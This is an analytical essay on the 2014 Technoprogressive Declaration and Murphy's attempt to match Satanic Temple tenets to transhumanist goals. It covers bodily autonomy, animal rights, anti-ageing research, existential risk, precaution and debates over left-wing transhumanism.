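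The drafters began from the claim that the world is "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and that emerging technologies could make it much better or much worse. Their main demands were:

- good regulation of new technologies, and access to them for everyone;
- far more government research into anti-ageing therapies, and faster approval of drugs and devices;
- a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong education for every human being, as machines destroy more jobs than they create;
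- rights for "all persons, human or not";
- work with other movements, and across borders, to reduce existential risks.

They also promised solidarity with campaigns for workers, reproductive rights, drug law reform, disabled people, sexual and gender minorities, and digital rights. Hughes recommended such alliances in a talk that month, which he outlined in IEET's *What is Technoprogressive Thought?* (2014). In *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, Twyman (2014) hoped instead to transcend "the traditional politics of Left and Right where possible", although a guaranteed income and universal healthcare are recognisably left-wing demands.

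Demands for strong regulation and for faster approval can conflict. Transhumanists who met in Brussels in November 2017 recommitted themselves to the Declaration and added that regulation should be "adaptive and agile, rather than heavyweight and anachronistic", as Wood reported on dw2blog. They did not specify how much evidence a regulator should require before approving an anti-ageing drug, the question on which the two demands are most likely to conflict.

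### Matching the tenets to the Declaration

Murphy wrote as an atheist and a member of the Satanic Temple. He explained that its members hold secular views and use its status as a religion to fight religiously motivated injustice in court and elsewhere. He distinguished it from the Church of Satan, whose leader Anton LaVey supported the ideas of Ayn Rand, a novelist who championed free markets. Christian transhumanists already had an association, and Murphy thought a "Satanic Transhumanist Association" might follow.

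His closest match is with the Temple's third tenet, which holds that one's body is "subject to one's own will alone". Murphy equated this with morphological freedom, the right to alter one's body or leave it unaltered. This right would protect both future cyborgs and people who wished to remain human. He also applied it to abortion and to transgender people's freedom to express their gender physically. The Declaration does not name morphological freedom, but it supports reproductive rights and "bodily self-determination", which amount to much the same thing.

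However, the word "alone" makes the tenet go further than the Declaration. A patient who wanted an untested gene therapy could appeal to the tenet, while the Declaration calls for such therapies to be well regulated. A technoprogressive could answer that stopping a company from selling a treatment does not violate the buyer's body. Murphy did not discuss this case.

The match on compassion is looser. Members of the Temple should show "compassion and empathy towards all creatures", which Murphy connected with the Declaration's demand for rights for nonhuman persons, but not every creature is a person. A hen can suffer, and so deserves compassion, even if it lacks the self-awareness that Murphy associated with personhood. He also expected animals to gain a right "to not be eaten" once companies could sell laboratory-grown meat successfully. This prediction is plausible, because people give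 up a habit more easily when they have a substitute, but it is odd as an account of rights, since an animal with such a right would have it before the substitute was available.

This part of the essay deals only with animals, although Murphy had already argued that sentient robots should have union rights. Participants in the Brussels meeting explicitly included machines, declaring that they were ready to extend personhood to "synthetic life forms" as these became more sentient.

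### Scientific evidence and the anti-science left

Under the Temple's fifth tenet, beliefs should "conform to our best scientific understanding of the world". Murphy used the tenet to criticise people who think that genetically modified crops are harmful or that vaccines cause autism. He considered anti-ageing research the most important case. He accused the American government of refusing to recognise this science while spending billions of dollars on invasions and drone strikes, and he quoted the Declaration's call for more public funding.

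The disputes over crops and vaccines are about evidence, but the one over funding is mainly about priorities. A senator could accept every published finding on ageing and still prefer to spend the money on malaria. To persuade that senator, Murphy would have to show that anti-ageing research is a better use of it. He could have argued, for example, that ageing raises the risk of many diseases that governments already pay to treat.

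Two years earlier, in *Immortality is NOT a Waste of Time*, Murphy had replied to a similar objection from the blogger John N. Gray, who thought that life is too unpredictable for attempts to avoid death to be worth the time, money and anxiety. Gray imagined a "freezer-centered society" that devoted its income and passions to keeping bodies frozen. Murphy called the argument absurd and the imagery fear-mongering. But Gray's objection was about how to spend a life, which scientific findings alone could not settle.

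Murphy's fullest criticism of anti-science views was probably the essay *Neo-Malthusians, Luddites, and the rise of the Anti-Science Left*, but no copy has turned up, and the Lifeboat Foundation profile gives only the title. Neo-Malthusians believe that population growth will outrun the Earth's resources. Luddites, named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, oppose new technology.

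The title resembles the subtitle of *Science Left Behind*, a 2012 book by Alex Berezow and Hank Campbell on "the Rise of the Anti-Scientific Left", so Murphy may have had that book in mind. Scientific American's *The Liberals' War on Science* quotes their claim that if conservatives had declared war on science, "progressives have declared Armageddon". Other writers thought such comparisons were unfair to the left. IEET's *Rejection of Tomorrow* called both sides' anti-science movements "crazy" but conceded that the left's was smaller. Murphy's 2015 essay doesn't blame the left for opposition to genetically modified crops or vaccines, so it is unclear how far he agreed with Berezow and Campbell.

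### Mistakes and existential risk

The Temple's sixth tenet begins "People are fallible" and requires anyone who makes a mistake to try to correct it and repair the harm. Murphy thought this especially important because of the existential risks that could come from artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic modification. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. He held transhumanists responsible for their own actions and for "the actions of advanced technologies", and told them to "fix all mistakes and help alleviate all risks".

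He then quoted the Declaration's promise to work with movements that reduce existential risks, to teach them about threats they do not yet take seriously, and to propose ways that technology could help. He wrote that for transhumanists this meant "more than fixing mistakes when they occur", and that they should educate the population and create a dialogue about possible risks in order to develop plans that would "help mitigate any risk if and when they materialize".

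A duty to repair mistakes is useful only if somebody survives to carry it out. The developer of a modified crop that spreads into neighbouring fields can compensate the farmers and help them remove it, but nobody could make amends for an engineered virus that killed everyone. The tenet therefore does not cover the worst risks that Murphy discussed under it, and his call for planning goes beyond it. He could still have based that call on the tenet's opening words, because people who know they are fallible should expect to make mistakes with dangerous technologies and should take the most care where a mistake could not be repaired.

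Even plans made in advance for what to do "if and when" a risk materialises may come too late, because they take effect only once the disaster has begun. They would help with a disaster that develops slowly or leaves survivors, but the only good plan against extinction is one that prevents it. Murphy may have meant to include prevention, since he also wanted to alleviate risks and the sentence he quoted from the Declaration is about reducing them.

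Concern about these dangers was common among transhumanists. The University of Edinburgh's copy of the *Transhumanist Declaration*, a separate and earlier statement of the movement's principles, warns of "serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies". In his passage, Murphy added a call for public education but did not explain how or when an AI system might cause a catastrophe. He proposed no technical remedy or regulation.

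More specific proposals already existed. Goertzel (2015), discussing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a paper of the same name, wrote that Bostrom wanted heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps its restriction to a small group of government-approved researchers. Zoltan Istvan of the Transhumanist Party, whom Murphy named as an ally on LGBTQ+ equality, also called in his campaign platform for stronger government policies against existential risks, including AI, plagues, asteroids and nuclear war.

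The essay covered seven tenets and had little room for such detail, and Murphy had already endorsed regulation in general by signing the Declaration. No later article by him on AI risk has been found, but his profiles list only some of his work, so this short passage may not represent his whole view.

### Precaution and the proactionary principle

This concern about risk need not conflict with the name of Murphy's blog, *The Proactionary Transhumanist*, which IEET still listed in July 2015. Nothing he explicitly asked for would limit the freedom to innovate that More's proactionary principle protects, because researchers can carry on working while the public learns about the dangers and officials write plans.

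A conflict could arise if one of the plans required a ban. Suppose a laboratory wanted to release self-copying nanomachines that would clean up oil spills but had a small chance of destroying all life. A precautionary regulator would refuse permission until the laboratory had shown they were safe. A follower of More would weigh the cleaner sea against the danger and might also refuse, because the possible loss is so great. The two would disagree more often about smaller risks, such as a promising drug with uncertain side effects. Murphy's views are therefore compatible, but he did not say which restrictions he would accept.

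Other transhumanists have turned the word "proactionary" into a political label. Thomas's 2025 critical history, *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, describes how Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska divided politics into "up" and "down" instead of left and right. "Up" is transhumanist and proactionary, while "down" is precautionary and environmentally minded. Murphy does not fit neatly into either category, because he wanted radical enhancement but also signed a call for regulation and shared wealth.

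### The dispute over left-wing transhumanism

According to Hughes, left-wing transhumanists are not a tiny minority. In Technoprogressive Hub's *Left Transhumanism*, a recent conversation with the socialist Luis Arroyo, he recalled that about 40% of members were on the left and about 20% were libertarians in surveys he had run as an officer of the World Transhumanist Association. He added that the movement had changed significantly since then, partly because of billionaires' money.

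Hughes pointed out that many people on the left oppose the technology, which makes the alliance difficult. Senator Bernie Sanders's campaign against AI data centres worried him, and he saw in it a "Luddite current on the left". He wanted AI regulated but did not want to oppose the data centres wholesale. His complaint recalls the title of Murphy's missing essay, but Hughes was criticising his own side, as he has belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1982.

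Arroyo, who is also a member and is vice chairman of the New York Transhumanist Party, replied that the left has reasons for its opposition. Data centres use water and can displace communities, and many people feel that AI is "built by and for the billionaire class". He agreed that opponents were rejecting the technology along with its owners. He thought the left might respond differently if the public shared in the benefits and the builders met environmental standards and compensated local people.

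This is a good answer to critics whose main complaint is ownership, but it would not satisfy those who object to AI itself, because public ownership does not make a dangerous system safe. The Declaration anticipates some disagreement of this kind, since it proposes to show its allies "the radical possibilities of technologies that they often ignore".

Critics outside the movement doubt that transhumanism can serve the left at all. Thomas acknowledges its socialist forerunners and Hughes's technoprogressive wing, but finds a persistent assumption in transhumanist thought that technology can lift people above political and ethical conflict. He argues that this assumption now suits the very rich, because present injustices look small beside the trillions of digital minds that might live in the future. He says the belief that technology can overcome every limit also lets its owners dream of leaving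 for space or a bunker without repairing the damage they have done.

Émile Torres makes a related criticism of the movement's interest in risk. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Sirius, Torres recalls an early definition of existential risk as "anything that might prevent us from creating a posthuman civilization". By that definition, a permanent worldwide ban on enhancement would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived happily under it. Murphy's call to mitigate risks doesn't depend on this definition, because a disaster that kills everyone is bad whether or not anyone wants to become posthuman.

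Wood, one of the Declaration's drafters, objected to "TESCREAL", Torres's label for transhumanism and several related movements. In Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, he compared the label to the stereotype that everyone from Aberdeen is mean with money. Arroyo answers the charge of escapism on more political grounds, rejecting the fantasy of building a private society as "fundamentally incompatible with a left politics of universality". Hughes likewise wants longevity treatments for everyone, not only for people who can fly to an offshore clinic.

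These replies show that a transhumanist can reject what Thomas describes, but not which side has more influence. Arroyo concedes that leftists see the billionaires first and "walk away". Murphy's essay gives some support to each side of the dispute. He relied on technology to remove a moral conflict by postponing animals' right not to be eaten until there is laboratory-grown meat. But he also cited the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that technology cannot bring peace and justice without ethical guidance, and he asked transhumanists to join existing campaigns for equality.
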